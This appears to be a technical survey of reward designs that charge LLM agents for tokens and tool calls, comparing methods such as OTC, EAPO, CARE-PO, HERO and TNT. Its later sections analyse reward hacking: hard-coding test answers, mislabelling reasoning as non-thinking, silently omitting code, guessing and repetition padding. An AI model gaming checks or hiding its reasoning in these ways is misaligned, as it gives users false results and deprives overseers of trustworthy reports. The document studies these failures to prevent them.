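Counting calls is simple and works well when each call costs about the same, but it works badly when one call is a file search and another is a request to a large model. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) trains a model to coordinate other models and tools, so the number of calls is a poor measure of cost for such a system. Its reward includes correctness, efficiency and the user's preferences.

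The price of an agent's tokens is the measure closest to what users care about, and a trainer can calculate it from the transcript by treating any text that repeats the start of the previous request as cached. But the weights for each type of token go out of date as prices change. OpenRouter's October 2026 newsletter reported that cached input on the newest models was priced at a twentieth of new input, down from a tenth. Price also differs from the provider's own cost. Diogo argues that rereading is the biggest expense for developers but costs providers close to nothing. A company that trains an agent to run on its own servers might therefore choose different weights from one that buys tokens.

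Time reflects delays that the other measures miss, since a test suite that runs for ten minutes is only one call and perhaps 200 tokens. But time also depends on how busy the servers are, so a reward based on it would be noisy. Waiting can also raise the bill. According to OpenAI's *Better prompt caching for GPT-6* (2026), the caching discount applies to text that a developer reuses within 30 minutes, so if an agent waits an hour for its tests, the developer may have to pay full price for the agent's history again.

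The agent isn't penalized for tokens the designer leaves out of the count, so it can game the reward by using more of them. For training, a reasonable choice is to count all tokens and weight each type by its price.

### A charge on every tool call

OTC (Optimal Tool Calls), which Hongru Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the usual reference point for penalties on tool calls. Its reward combines correctness with an efficiency term that favours attempts with fewer calls. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes the aim as cutting redundant calls without losing correct answers.

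Agents do seem to make many unnecessary calls. Ye and colleagues examined 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks that involve web searches, files and code. They judged that the agents could have deleted or merged 68% of the calls without losing the evidence for their answers. But the most common kind of waste, a call that returned nothing new, was also the least harmful. Wrong answers were more often associated with repeated calls and with clues that the agent saw but never followed up, and a count of calls captures neither well.

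Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning When Not to Act* that a uniform charge penalizes a needless tool call on an easy question as much as a useful one on a hard question. Early in training, when the agent hasn't yet learned to use its tools, the charge may teach it to avoid them.

Ye and colleagues raise a separate problem with OTC, which compares each attempt with the correct attempt in its group that made the fewest calls. This standard tightens as the agent improves. Once the agent usually takes five calls, some attempt will succeed with four, and four becomes the standard. If every attempt in a group makes no calls, they all receive the same efficiency reward, so the agent has no incentive from that reward to start making calls again. Ye and colleagues saw a 27-billion-parameter model drift towards making no calls partway through training under a conventional efficiency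 reward.

OTC did poorly on software tasks in Li and colleagues' comparison. On SWE-bench Verified it solved 32.4% of tasks with 4.0 million tokens, compared with 37.4% and 6.8 million for plain GRPO. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages, it solved 17.0%, three percentage points less than the model did before training. *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a charge that depends on difficulty, also reports that OTC lowers accuracy on maths problems. That comparison is uneven, because OTC was allowed up to three calls per problem and AdaTIR only one.

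*ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains a model to check scientific claims against charts and text, offers evidence in OTC's favour. Adding OTC's efficiency term raised accuracy on two benchmarks by 4.2 and 5.1 points, cut tool calls per example from 1.05 to 0.74, and halved the length of responses. The test prompt encouraged tool use, which probably made the model trained without the term look more wasteful than usual. Still, a flat penalty on calls may do little harm when a task needs about one call, but a lot when it needs dozens.

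### Scaling the charge by how often the agent succeeds

Chen and colleagues designed EAPO (Efficient Agentic Policy Optimization) to address the problem with uniform charges. The agent attempts each question 16 times, including at least two attempts without access to tools. In those attempts, the prompt forbids tools and the software blocks any tool calls the model still makes. Without these attempts, training would rarely produce evidence of whether the agent could answer unaided, because agents trained with tools seldom try.

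The trainer then adjusts each attempt's reward. If p is the share of attempts that are correct and k is the number of calls an attempt makes beyond the cheapest correct one, the reward becomes

R′ = [1 − p × (1 − e^(−βk))] × R

For maths, the original reward R is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a formatting error. Attempts without tools have k = 0. Chen and colleagues set β to 1.

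Suppose 12 of 16 attempts at an easy question are correct, including one that used no tools. That attempt earns 1, while a correct attempt with two calls earns 1 − 0.75 × 0.865 = 0.35. On a harder question, only four of 16 attempts are correct, and the fewest calls among them is two. A correct attempt with four calls also uses two more than the minimum, but it earns 1 − 0.25 × 0.865 = 0.78. The penalty is therefore weak while the agent still gets most attempts at a question wrong. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, changing β made little difference to accuracy over about the first 25 training steps, when most answers were still wrong.

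The formula could cause trouble in two ways. First, it shrinks the negative reward for a formatting error as calls increase, so on the easy question a badly formatted attempt with two extra calls receives -0.35 instead of -1. Second, the standard number of calls still comes from the agent's own attempts. One lucky guess without tools sets it to zero and makes every careful success with tools look wasteful, although the penalty for extra calls stays small if few attempts succeed.

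EAPO did better than plain GRPO on average over nine benchmarks, five in maths and four that require looking up facts. Chen and colleagues report improvements of 7% to 10% in relative terms on three models, with 18% to 25% fewer calls. These are the averages for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

| Benchmarks | Score, GRPO | Score, EAPO | Calls, GRPO | Calls, EAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (accuracy) | 60.2 | 63.5 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
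| Fact-finding (F1, overlap with the right answer) | 46.8 | 51.6 | 2.87 | 2.08 |

For this model, all of the saving came from the fact-finding questions. The charge explains only part of the gain in accuracy, because EAPO also reinforces uncertain tokens more strongly in correct answers and penalizes confident ones more strongly in wrong answers. On HotpotQA, a fact-finding benchmark, removing the charge raised calls from 1.99 to 3.49 and lowered F1 from 54.1 to 51.2. Removing the token weighting lowered F1 by about as much. Chen and colleagues didn't run OTC, so their case against uniform charges rests on argument and the comparison with plain GRPO.

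EAPO wouldn't transfer easily to coding agents. An agent that can't open a file has almost no chance of fixing the date bug. Its tool-free attempts would fail on nearly every task, so we couldn't learn from them which calls it needed.

### Fixing the number of calls in advance

To stop the standard from drifting, Ye and colleagues set it before training. Their method, CARE-PO, starts with a successful attempt at each task. A judge model reduces that attempt to its essential steps and lists the evidence that each step needs, and the number of steps becomes the task's budget, B. The cost of a new attempt is

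u = (calls + repeated calls) / B + (1 − share of the evidence found)

A repeated call counts twice. A correct attempt earns 1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ(1 − u)), where γ sets how steeply the reward falls with cost. With a budget of four and γ = 1, a correct attempt that finds all the evidence earns 1.23 with two calls, 1 with four and 0.77 with six. The reward for a correct answer stays between 0.5 and 1.5, so cost cannot outweigh correctness. A failed attempt earns partial credit for the evidence it found, but always less than a successful one.

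The evidence term removes most of the incentive to guess. If the agent answers correctly without making any calls, it has found no evidence, so the attempt's cost is one full budget and it receives a reward of 1, the same as an attempt that used all four calls. A wrong answer without calls receives 0. Ye and colleagues also add the known successful attempt to every group. If all of the agent's own attempts fail without using tools, the added success raises the group's average reward above theirs, which gives those attempts negative advantages.

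The number of calls stayed well above zero in training for all three model sizes. The prompt can ask for low or high effort, which changes γ, so each trained model has two settings. In five of the six settings, the trained models solved more GAIA tasks with fewer calls than the untrained models. In the sixth, the trained model solved as many with 58.6% fewer calls. On four other question sets, the 4- and 27-billion-parameter models kept or improved their success rates, but the 9-billion-parameter model's success rate fell somewhat in both settings.

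The method needs a solved example of every training task, and the budget is only as accurate as the judge's estimate of which steps were essential. A wrong budget changes how strongly the reward favours fewer calls, but extra calls still never increase the reward.

### HERO's charge on coding agents

Li and colleagues designed HERO (Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning) for software tasks that take dozens of turns. It keeps success and cost apart until the last step:

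1. It adds up all input and output tokens over all turns, without a discount for cached text.
2. It calculates an ordinary GRPO advantage from success alone.
3. It compares each attempt's tokens with the median for attempts with the same outcome. An attempt at or below the median gets an efficiency score of 1. One that uses c tokens against a median of B gets 1 − tanh(c/B − 1). HERO standardises these scores over the group to get an efficiency advantage.
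4. It subtracts a further amount in turns where the model was unusually sure of what to write.
5. It multiplies the efficiency part by a weight w that depends on the share p of attempts that succeed: w = 0.3 × (p − 0.6) / 0.4. If p is 0.6 or lower, w is zero.
6. It adds the two parts and clips the result, so that a success never has a negative advantage and a failure never has a positive one.

Failed attempts at software tasks usually use more tokens than successful ones. If HERO compared all attempts with one median, the efficiency score would mostly reflect whether an attempt passed the tests. The third step therefore compares successful and failed attempts separately.

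The next table shows a worked example for a group of five attempts, without the fourth step. Four attempts succeed, so p is 0.8 and w is 0.15.

| Attempt | Tests | Tokens (millions) | Success advantage | Efficiency advantage | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | 2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.58 |
| B | pass | 4 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.58 |
| C | pass | 4 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.58 |
| D | pass | 8 | +0.5 | −2.0 | +0.20 |
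| E | fail | 6 | −2.0 | +0.5 | −1.93 |

Training still reinforces D, the success that used the most tokens, but about a third as strongly as the others. Attempt A gains nothing for using half as many tokens as B, because the score stops rising once token use falls below the median. As in Arora and Zanette's reward, standardising also hides the size of the overrun, so D's efficiency advantage would still have been −2.0 if it had used 4.1 million tokens.

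The same cancellation made GRPO collapse under length penalties, but HERO limits the damage in two ways. It applies the weight after standardising, so a small weight produces a small penalty. It also sets the weight to zero when every attempt in a group fails, so it never rewards the shortest failure.

Clipping matters most when nearly every attempt succeeds. With 15 successes out of 16, each success has an advantage of only +0.26, so an efficiency penalty could easily push the advantage of a success that used many tokens below zero. In the earlier group of four successful attempts at the date bug, the longest would get 0 under HERO instead of −1.34, and the two shortest would get +0.25 each. These figures again leave out the fourth step.

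HERO's 60% gate turns the charge off for tasks that the agent usually fails. Since the untrained model solved only about a third of the benchmark, the charge was probably off for many tasks early in training. Li and colleagues' training curves fit this, since token use rose until step 40 and then fell while the success rate stayed high.

### Results on software tasks

Li and colleagues trained three Qwen3.5 models on 640 software tasks in several programming languages, with 16 attempts per task. Each cell gives the share of tasks solved and the average tokens per task, in millions.

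| Model and benchmark | Before training | Plain GRPO | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, Verified | 32.8% / 4.5 | 37.4% / 6.8 | 40.0% / 4.5 |
| 9B, Verified | 45.0% / 4.5 | 47.0% / 5.9 | 49.2% / 3.5 |
| 35B, Verified | 57.2% / 2.9 | 59.2% / 5.2 | 60.6% / 2.7 |
| 4B, Multilingual | 20.0% / 4.0 | 22.0% / 7.6 | 24.3% / 4.5 |
| 9B, Multilingual | 29.3% / 4.3 | 31.0% / 6.0 | 34.0% / 4.1 |
| 35B, Multilingual | 40.3% / 3.2 | 43.0% / 5.4 | 45.0% / 2.9 |

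HERO solved more tasks than GRPO in all six comparisons and used about 40% fewer tokens on average. The reduction in tokens is far too large to be noise, but the differences in success are small. The largest model's 1.4-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is seven tasks out of 500, and passing that benchmark's tests doesn't guarantee a good fix.

Most of HERO's saving is relative to GRPO. Compared with the untrained models, HERO used fewer tokens in four of the six cases, and the 4B model's estimated monetary cost on SWE-bench Verified was unchanged. The designer gets the benefit of reinforcement learning without the usual rise in cost.

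The 4B model trained with HERO saved tokens by taking fewer turns, 66 on average compared with 95 when trained with GRPO. Both versions produced roughly 27,000 tokens of their own text per task, about 50% more than the untrained model, so a penalty on generated text would have been about the same for both.

It is less clear why a reward that also penalizes token use should lead an agent to solve more tasks. One possible reason is that a long history fills with irrelevant files and failed edits, which make the next step harder to choose. Another is that shorter attempts are less likely to reach the limits of 200 turns and 131,072 tokens of context.

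The software around the model made as much difference as the training. Li and colleagues ran the experiments above in Claude Code, a program that gives the model its tools and manages its history. When they tested the same 4B models in a simpler program, mini-SWE-agent, the untrained model solved 39.5% of the tasks with 4.0 million tokens, which was more than the GRPO-trained model solved in Claude Code, and with far fewer tokens. HERO still did better than GRPO in mini-SWE-agent, solving 43.0% with 4.0 million tokens compared with 41.2% with 5.2 million. A designer should probably try a few such programs before training anything.

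### Which parts of HERO mattered

Li and colleagues removed the parts of HERO one at a time, using the 4B model on SWE-bench Verified:

| Version | Tasks solved | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Full HERO | 40.0% | 4.5 |
| Without the gate or clipping | 29.2% | 2.1 |
| Without the gate | 36.0% | 3.8 |
| Without clipping | 37.8% | 4.1 |
| One median for all attempts | 38.2% | 5.9 |
| Without the comparison of whole attempts | 39.0% | 6.0 |
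| Without the charge on single turns | 37.8% | 4.9 |

The gate and the clipping did the most to preserve task success. With both removed, the agent solved fewer tasks than before training, so the efficiency penalty had more than cancelled the benefit of learning. Keeping either one prevented most of that loss. Comparing whole attempts produced most of the token savings.

Rewards designed for single responses did worse on these tasks. A model trained with Arora and Zanette's reward solved 37.4% of them using 6.4 million tokens, about the same as with plain GRPO. A model trained with LASER, which uses a fixed length threshold, solved 33.2% using 3.4 million. But Li and colleagues had set that threshold at 8,192 generated tokens, less than half of what the untrained model wrote per task. With a higher threshold, the model might have solved more.

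### Confidence as a sign of waste

HERO averages entropy over each turn and penalises the 20% of turns in the group with the lowest averages. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so it is low when the model is almost certain what to write. A turn with half the threshold entropy loses 0.46 from its efficiency advantage, and a turn with almost none loses 0.76. With w at 0.15, these penalties shrink to 0.07 and 0.11, which is modest compared with the +0.5 for a success.

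The idea comes from Li and colleagues' observation that agents' low-entropy turns were more likely to repeat the previous call, to belong to a run of at least 15 turns that only searched or read files, or to produce a tool error. This correlation makes sense for repeated calls, since copying text already in the history requires little choice.

They also tested the assumption more directly by penalising other turns instead.

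| Turns penalised | Tasks solved | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 4.9 |
| Lowest-entropy 20% | 40.0% | 4.5 |
| Random 20% | 36.8% | 5.4 |
| Highest-entropy 20% | 36.0% | 6.0 |

This is good evidence that entropy carries some information about which turns are wasteful, because penalising random turns was worse than penalising none. It doesn't show that most of the penalised turns were wasteful, because HERO always selects a fifth of the turns, even if the agent needed all of them. Li and colleagues also found that penalising a larger share generally lowered the success rate.

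Useful turns can have low entropy too. Suppose an error message names the exact line of the date bug. The agent can then write the edit with near certainty, so HERO may penalise the turn that fixes the bug. Clipping keeps the turn's advantage from falling below zero in a successful attempt, but the fix may still get less credit than the higher-entropy search before it. Ye and colleagues describe another method, TEPO, which measures efficiency by the share of calls that reduce the model's uncertainty. TEPO would count the call that returned the error message as efficient, even though that call led to the kind of confident edit that HERO penalises.

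Entropy is thus a third proxy in HERO's reward, alongside test results and token counts. Some of what it detects, such as repeated calls, is easy to measure directly. CARE-PO recognises them by comparing each call with earlier ones. A reward can then penalise the repetition without penalising an agent for being sure of its next step.

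## How models game the combined reward

Entropy, token counts and test results can all improve while the work they are meant to measure gets worse. The reward curve still looks normal when this happens, so the designer has to look for the problem elsewhere. A drop in quality can also happen without gaming, when the designer has set the token penalty too high.

### Gaming and a badly set price

With a penalty of 0.02 per thousand tokens, policy A from the earlier comparison gets a higher reward than policy B because it uses fewer tokens, so training can move a model from B to A and lower its accuracy by 20 points. This isn't gaming, because the verifier correctly counts the solved tasks, the token count correctly reflects the cost, and the formula rewards trading accuracy for fewer tokens. Lowering the penalty would fix the problem.

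In gaming, one of the measurements is wrong. Let q be the real quality of a solution, from 0 to 1, and c its real cost, converted into tokens. The designer wants a high value of q − λc, but the reward is s − λn. The reward therefore overstates the value of an attempt by

(s − q) + λ × (c − n)

The term s − q is positive when the verifier passes a bad solution, and c − n is positive when the token count misses part of the cost. To distinguish gaming from a poorly chosen λ, a designer can score a sample of attempts by hand. If the newly trained model still beats the old one on q − λc, it is optimizing the intended tradeoff, and any unwanted behavior comes from the choice of λ. If it no longer beats the old one, it has been gaming the reward.

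### When a reward can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. They call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies, π and π′, satisfies

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J is the average reward that a policy earns. If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ the true reward, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. In the paper's example, a person values cleaning each of three rooms equally. If a robot earns reward only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because no choice of rooms earns more proxy reward than another while earning less true reward. If it earns reward only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, but less true reward.

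Their main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains some policy and all its close neighbours. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

Suppose a correct patch for the date bug and a hard-coded one both pass the tests and use the same number of tokens. They get the same proxy reward, though the designer prefers the correct one. If the hard-coded patch used a few fewer tokens, it would get a higher proxy reward, but the designer would still prefer the correct one. If the reward depended only on success, the two would stay tied. So wherever a test suite lets incorrect solutions pass, a token penalty favors whichever passing solution uses the fewest tokens.

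Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds when the policies are limited to those within any fixed margin of the best score, or to those that behave almost deterministically. But for a finite set of policies, such as a handful of saved checkpoints, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward nearly always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original statement of this result, which fails for a set of two policies because a proxy that scores them differently either agrees with the true reward or reverses it. The corrected result shows only that an unhackable proxy exists, so the one the designer chose may still be hackable.

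The theorem shows that a harmful change of policy exists, but not that training will find it. It also applies only approximately to a language model, because the model's weights can't produce every possible policy. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticises it as clearly too restrictive. How often training finds such changes is an empirical question. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. When the reward combines success with token cost, the evidence suggests that models game it in a few recurring ways.

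### Reasoning under another label

Some reasoning models can decide for each problem whether to think before answering. The model writes its thinking between an opening and a closing marker, and then writes the solution. If it closes the thinking immediately, the response counts as "non-thinking". Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Think*, introduced a training method called AutoThink that pays extra for correct answers of this kind:

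| Response | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With thinking | 1 | 0 |
| Without thinking | 2 | −1 |

This reward depends on the position of a marker, so a model can write the closing marker first and then reason at length in the solution, which falsely labels the attempt as one without reasoning. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p when it reasons. The attempt earns p on average with the correct label and 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 with the false one, which is more whenever p is above 0.5. When p is 0.8, the false label earns 1.4 and the correct one 0.8.

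AutoThink's first stage adjusts these rewards to keep both kinds of response in use, because under the plain table the model soon thought every time. In *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the small model from that stage. On AIME 2024, its "non-thinking" responses averaged 10,845 tokens and its thinking responses 11,976. It solved only 27% of these problems, so falsely labeling responses as non-thinking would have lowered its reward on them. It presumably learned to do this on easier training problems, where the false label raised its reward. After AutoThink's third stage, which adds a length penalty on correct answers, the "non-thinking" responses averaged 4,537 tokens. Tu and colleagues list this form of reward hacking first among their method's limitations.

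Two earlier remedies, Thinkless and AdaptThink, have drawbacks. Thinkless first fine-tunes the model on examples of both thinking and non-thinking responses. Of the methods that Gan and colleagues compared, it had the shortest non-thinking answers. But it needed about two million examples, 50 times the number of problems in the reinforcement learning, and after fine-tuning the model solved only about 10% of AIME problems. AdaptThink caps non-thinking answers at the same number of tokens for every question. Thinking through an easy problem can take fewer tokens than writing out the solution to a hard one, so a cap low enough to catch hidden thinking on easy problems also rules out legitimate non-thinking solutions to hard ones.

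Gan and colleagues' method, TNT, caps the length of non-thinking answers separately for each question. When a response uses thinking, the solution written afterward contains little further reasoning, so TNT averages the length of these solutions over the model's attempts at the question and sets the cap at twice that average. If no attempt used thinking, the cap is 1,000 tokens. A non-thinking answer above the cap earns −2, right or wrong, while one within it earns 2 if right and −1 if wrong, as before.

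On one problem about a continued fraction, the starting model used 1,342 tokens of thinking and 479 tokens of solution. If its other attempts were similar, the cap would be 958 tokens. The trained model's 579-token direct answer would fit under that cap, but the hidden thinking wouldn't.

To test the cap, Gan and colleagues trained the same model with and without it and counted the non-thinking answers that contained words typical of thinking, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". These are averages over three maths benchmarks:

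| Training | Step 100 | Step 300 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the cap | 3.9% | 17.9% | 94.2% |
| With the cap | 0% | 7.2% | 5.1% |

The steep rise without the cap is good evidence that the reward caused the mislabelling, since a habit of the starting model would have been present from the beginning. TNT also improved the overall results. Each cell below gives average accuracy and tokens over five maths benchmarks.

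| Starting model | Before training | AutoThink, third stage | TNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.0% / 12,736 | 40.0% / 6,352 | 41.0% / 5,893 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.0% / 6,612 | 43.4% / 6,362 | 43.5% / 3,908 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.0% / 9,833 | 52.3% / 6,165 | 54.2% / 4,760 |

Little of the saving came from skipping the thinking. The smallest trained model gave non-thinking answers to 2% of AIME 2024 problems and to no more than 29% on any benchmark. Most of the saving came from shorter thinking responses, which averaged 6,736 tokens, about half the starting model's length, even though TNT doesn't penalise their length. The cap on non-thinking responses seems to have mattered, because token use on AIME stayed high in the run without it, but it isn't clear how it shortened the thinking responses.

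A model could try to game TNT by writing longer solutions after its thinking, which would raise the cap. It has little incentive to do so, because the response with the longer solution gets no extra reward for it.

The clearest sign of mislabelled thinking is that "non-thinking" responses grow towards the length of thinking ones. Counting words such as "Wait" also helps, but a model can reason without them. Penalising every generated token removes the incentive to mislabel, because moving text across a marker no longer changes the reward. Counting only chain-of-thought tokens, as Lee and colleagues do, keeps that incentive, so a coding agent trained that way could move its reasoning into code comments or tool-call arguments.

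### Leaving out part of the work

A per-token penalty rewards a model for doing less of a task whenever the verifier doesn't detect the omission. Suppose an agent has to return a corrected file of 6,000 tokens, with a reward of 1 for passing and a penalty of 0.02 per thousand tokens. Stopping halfway reduces the penalty by 0.06, so it raises the expected reward if it lowers the chance of passing by less than six percentage points. This is likely if the tests cover only functions in the first half.

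In early 2026, two researchers looked for habits of this kind in Qwen3-4B. They trained it for 100 steps on maths problems, using Arora and Zanette's reward with α at 0.4, and then tested it on different tasks. One was to count the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens with one mistake, "independant". Accuracy fell from 94% before training to 84% after it. The original model recited the text word by word. The trained model, in half of its wrong answers, considered whole paragraphs at a time and reported no errors. Prompting it to work step by step brought back the word-by-word method, so training hadn't removed the ability.

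With 100 attempts per model, the drop is about 2.3 standard errors, which is suggestive but not strong evidence. The task is also one of only two that the researchers examined closely.

The other task was refactoring. The model received a class and had to turn one of its methods into a standalone function, then return the complete code. The researchers used a more heavily compressed version of the model here, with 60 further steps at α = 0.6. On two of the tasks, accuracy dropped sharply. The model wrote the new function correctly but often stopped copying the class where the old method had been, leaving out every method after it.

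None of the missing methods needed changes. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method did need an edit, the model's performance recovered fully. They interpreted this to mean that the model makes every change that matters and skips only the copying, so it completes the task "in essence". That is fair if a programmer merges the change by hand. But the request was for the full code, and anyone who replaced the old file with the model's output would lose working methods. A judge model that read the chain of thought couldn't detect the omissions because the reasoning didn't mention them.

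Strictly speaking, neither result is gaming. The training reward covered only maths, so omitting a method never earned a reward, and the habit must have spread from one kind of task to another. Omitting methods would be gaming if the model were trained on code with tests that didn't check for them.

The wider effects were small, and the researchers found no serious harm overall. A judge model compared answers to 100 real user questions and found no clear change in hallucination, confusion, tone or the amount of information. On 2,500 requests about fraud and deception, the model gave more refusals that were terse and fewer that were explained, but it complied at nearly the same rate. The trained models also acknowledged hints more often in their reasoning.

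A designer can detect omissions by comparing the output with what the task requires, for example by checking that every function in the old file still exists in the new one. Running the project's whole test suite, rather than only the tests for the changed function, penalizes omissions during training. Letting the agent submit an edit instead of a complete file also helps, because leaving out unchanged code is then the right behaviour.

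### Cheap ways past the tests

Exploiting the verifier often takes fewer tokens than solving the task. Suppose an honest fix passes the tests 80% of the time and takes 20,000 tokens, while an exploit, such as hard-coding the expected results, passes 70% of the time and takes 2,000. The next table gives the average reward for each. The sigmoid rows are calculated for a group in which half the successes are honest fixes and half are exploits.

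| Reward | Honest fix | Exploit | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.80 | 0.70 | Honest fix |
| Linear subtraction, 0.01 per thousand tokens | 0.60 | 0.68 | Exploit |
| Correct-only linear charge, 0.01 per thousand tokens | 0.64 | 0.69 | Exploit |
| Correct-only sigmoid multiplier, α = 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.66 | Honest fix |
| Correct-only sigmoid multiplier, α = 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.62 | Exploit |
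| Hard cap at 16,000 tokens | 0 | 0.70 | Exploit |

Under linear subtraction, the order reverses at a penalty of 0.10 / 18, or about 0.0056 per thousand tokens. A designer could easily have good reason to set a higher penalty, since 0.02 was right in the earlier example, where a solved task was worth $1.

HERO's efficiency score partly protects against short exploits, because it stops rising once token use falls below the median for successful attempts. As long as most successes are genuine, a 2,000-token exploit scores no better on efficiency than a 20,000-token fix. If exploits become the majority, the median falls to 2,000 tokens and genuine fixes score almost nothing on efficiency.

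All of this is an argument, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether a token penalty makes exploits more common. Work on exploits in coding tends to leave out token cost. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), for example, trains four models on programming contest problems with a deliberately leaky evaluator. It rewards them for passing that evaluator and formatting their reasoning correctly, and uses a strict evaluator only for auditing. Adding a token penalty to one arm of such an experiment would test the argument directly.

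Some exploits take many tokens. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a specification and visible tests, then ran their programs on held-out tests that a genuine solution would also pass. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised test inputs. A token penalty would discourage an exploit of that size. But the gap between visible and held-out pass rates grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. Genuine solutions also take the most tokens when the program is large, so a shortcut could save the most tokens there.

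That gap is the best sign of an exploited verifier. Zhao and colleagues report that every frontier agent they tested passed nearly all the visible tests, so the visible pass rate alone would have shown nothing wrong. When the reward penalizes token use, a sudden fall in tokens per success during training is another reason to read some of the solutions.

Tests that the agent can't see are also the main remedy. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 700 attempts by its competitive programming model. In 60 of them (8.6%), the program hard-coded sample answers or printed a constant guess. Of those 60, 59 failed all the hidden tests, and the one that passed also contained a correct general algorithm. If hidden tests cut the exploit's pass rate in the example from 70% to 2%, the exploit would earn more than the honest fix only at a penalty above 0.043 per thousand tokens. At 0.04, the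 penalty already cancels the honest fix's reward for success, so no sensible penalty would favour the exploit.

Keeping two sets of hidden tests makes sense. The trainer can use one to compute the reward and prevent the agent from reading it during an attempt. The other should never affect the reward, so that it remains an independent measure if the agent learns to exploit a weakness in the first.

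### Guessing where guesses pay

Rewarding the ratio of success to tokens favours guessing on almost any task. Subtracting a fixed penalty per token favours it only where guesses are often right, unless the penalty is large. For example, suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and 3,000 tokens of reasoning raise accuracy on a two-choice question from 50% to 55%. A ten-token guess then gets a higher reward once the penalty exceeds about 0.017 per thousand tokens. If the question were open-ended and a guess were almost never right, the penalty would have to exceed about 0.18.

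Scoring wrong answers at −1 instead of 0 doesn't stop models from guessing to save tokens. It doubles the difference in reward between right and wrong answers, which has the same effect as halving the token penalty. Designers get further by changing the questions, for instance by asking the model to write its own answer instead of picking from a list.

A model can drop its reasoning even without a length penalty. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas had scored higher on a benchmark. The reward was 3 for a right choice and −3 for a wrong one, plus or minus up to 1 for using the thinking marker and the answer label. Late in training, at around 24,000 steps, responses suddenly became much longer and the reward dropped sharply. Responses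 then shrank to 9 tokens, containing only what the format and the choice required, and stayed at that length while the reward returned to its earlier level.

A token limit may explain this. The trainer allowed at most 3,600 tokens, so when responses grew much longer, many were probably cut off before reaching an answer. Very short responses avoided that risk. The limit would then have acted as a length penalty, even though the formula contained none.

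Mule and colleagues call the result a clear case of reward hacking, but whether it is depends on what the reward was for. The 9-token answers earned about as much reward as the long ones had, so they were far better than blind guesses. In Wang and colleagues' collapsed run, Llama's answers also ended at 9 tokens, but its accuracy fell. Mule and colleagues' result would please someone who only wanted predictions, since the model reached the same accuracy with a fraction of the tokens. But they also wanted readable reasons, and the reward didn't measure the quality of those.

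The first fix was to penalize responses shorter than 600 characters, but the model then repeated three or four sentences before giving its choice. Fine-tuning on a small set of written explanations before the reinforcement learning worked better. The model then kept giving coherent reasons and reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 72.7% for the recipe without fine-tuning. But when the training method was Dr. GRPO, the fine-tuned model came to give only superficial reasons, such as that an idea was "more recent" when neither description gave a date.

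When a model guesses, its responses are nearly the same length however hard the question is. Another way to detect guessing is to ask each question twice, with the options in opposite order. Mule and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the model chose the right idea both times, which lowers a random guesser's score from 50% to 25%. They used this rule for evaluation, but a trainer could also apply it to the reward, though each question would have to be run twice.

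### Rewards for length buy repetition

Designers who worry about guessing sometimes make the opposite mistake and pay for longer responses. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, tried the reward

R = n / n_max + 1 for a correct response, and n / n_max − 1 for a wrong one

Although every correct response scores above every wrong one, the average reward can still rise while accuracy falls, as with the linear penalty on length. Lengthening responses from half the maximum to the full maximum adds 0.5 to the reward, as much as a 25-point rise in accuracy. In the experiment, responses grew longer and accuracy fell. More and more responses reached the context limit before they were complete, so Chen and colleagues recommend watching for a drop in the share of completed responses.

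Another experiment rewarded words associated with careful reasoning, such as "wait" and "verify", up to 20 per response. This also lengthened responses, but it didn't reduce accuracy in the same way. The cap was meant to stop the model from filling its responses with the rewarded words.

Length rewards can fail even when they apply only to wrong answers. In another experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward that penalised long wrong answers less than short ones, to encourage more thought on hard problems. With enough training, the model lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which suggests it was trying fewer approaches. The researchers then added a penalty for repeated sequences of words, which shortened the reasoning and improved benchmark results. The penalty worked best when applied to the repeated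 tokens instead of the whole response.

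## What shortened reasoning still shows about how an answer was reached

A chain of thought helps a model reach an answer and is also evidence of how it got there. If an agent writes in its reasoning that it copied the expected result for 29 February from the tests, a reviewer knows not to trust the patch, even though it passes. A reward based only on success and token count gives no credit for this evidence. At a penalty of 0.02 per thousand tokens, a 20-token sentence that reveals the reason for a choice without improving it lowers the reward by 0.0004.

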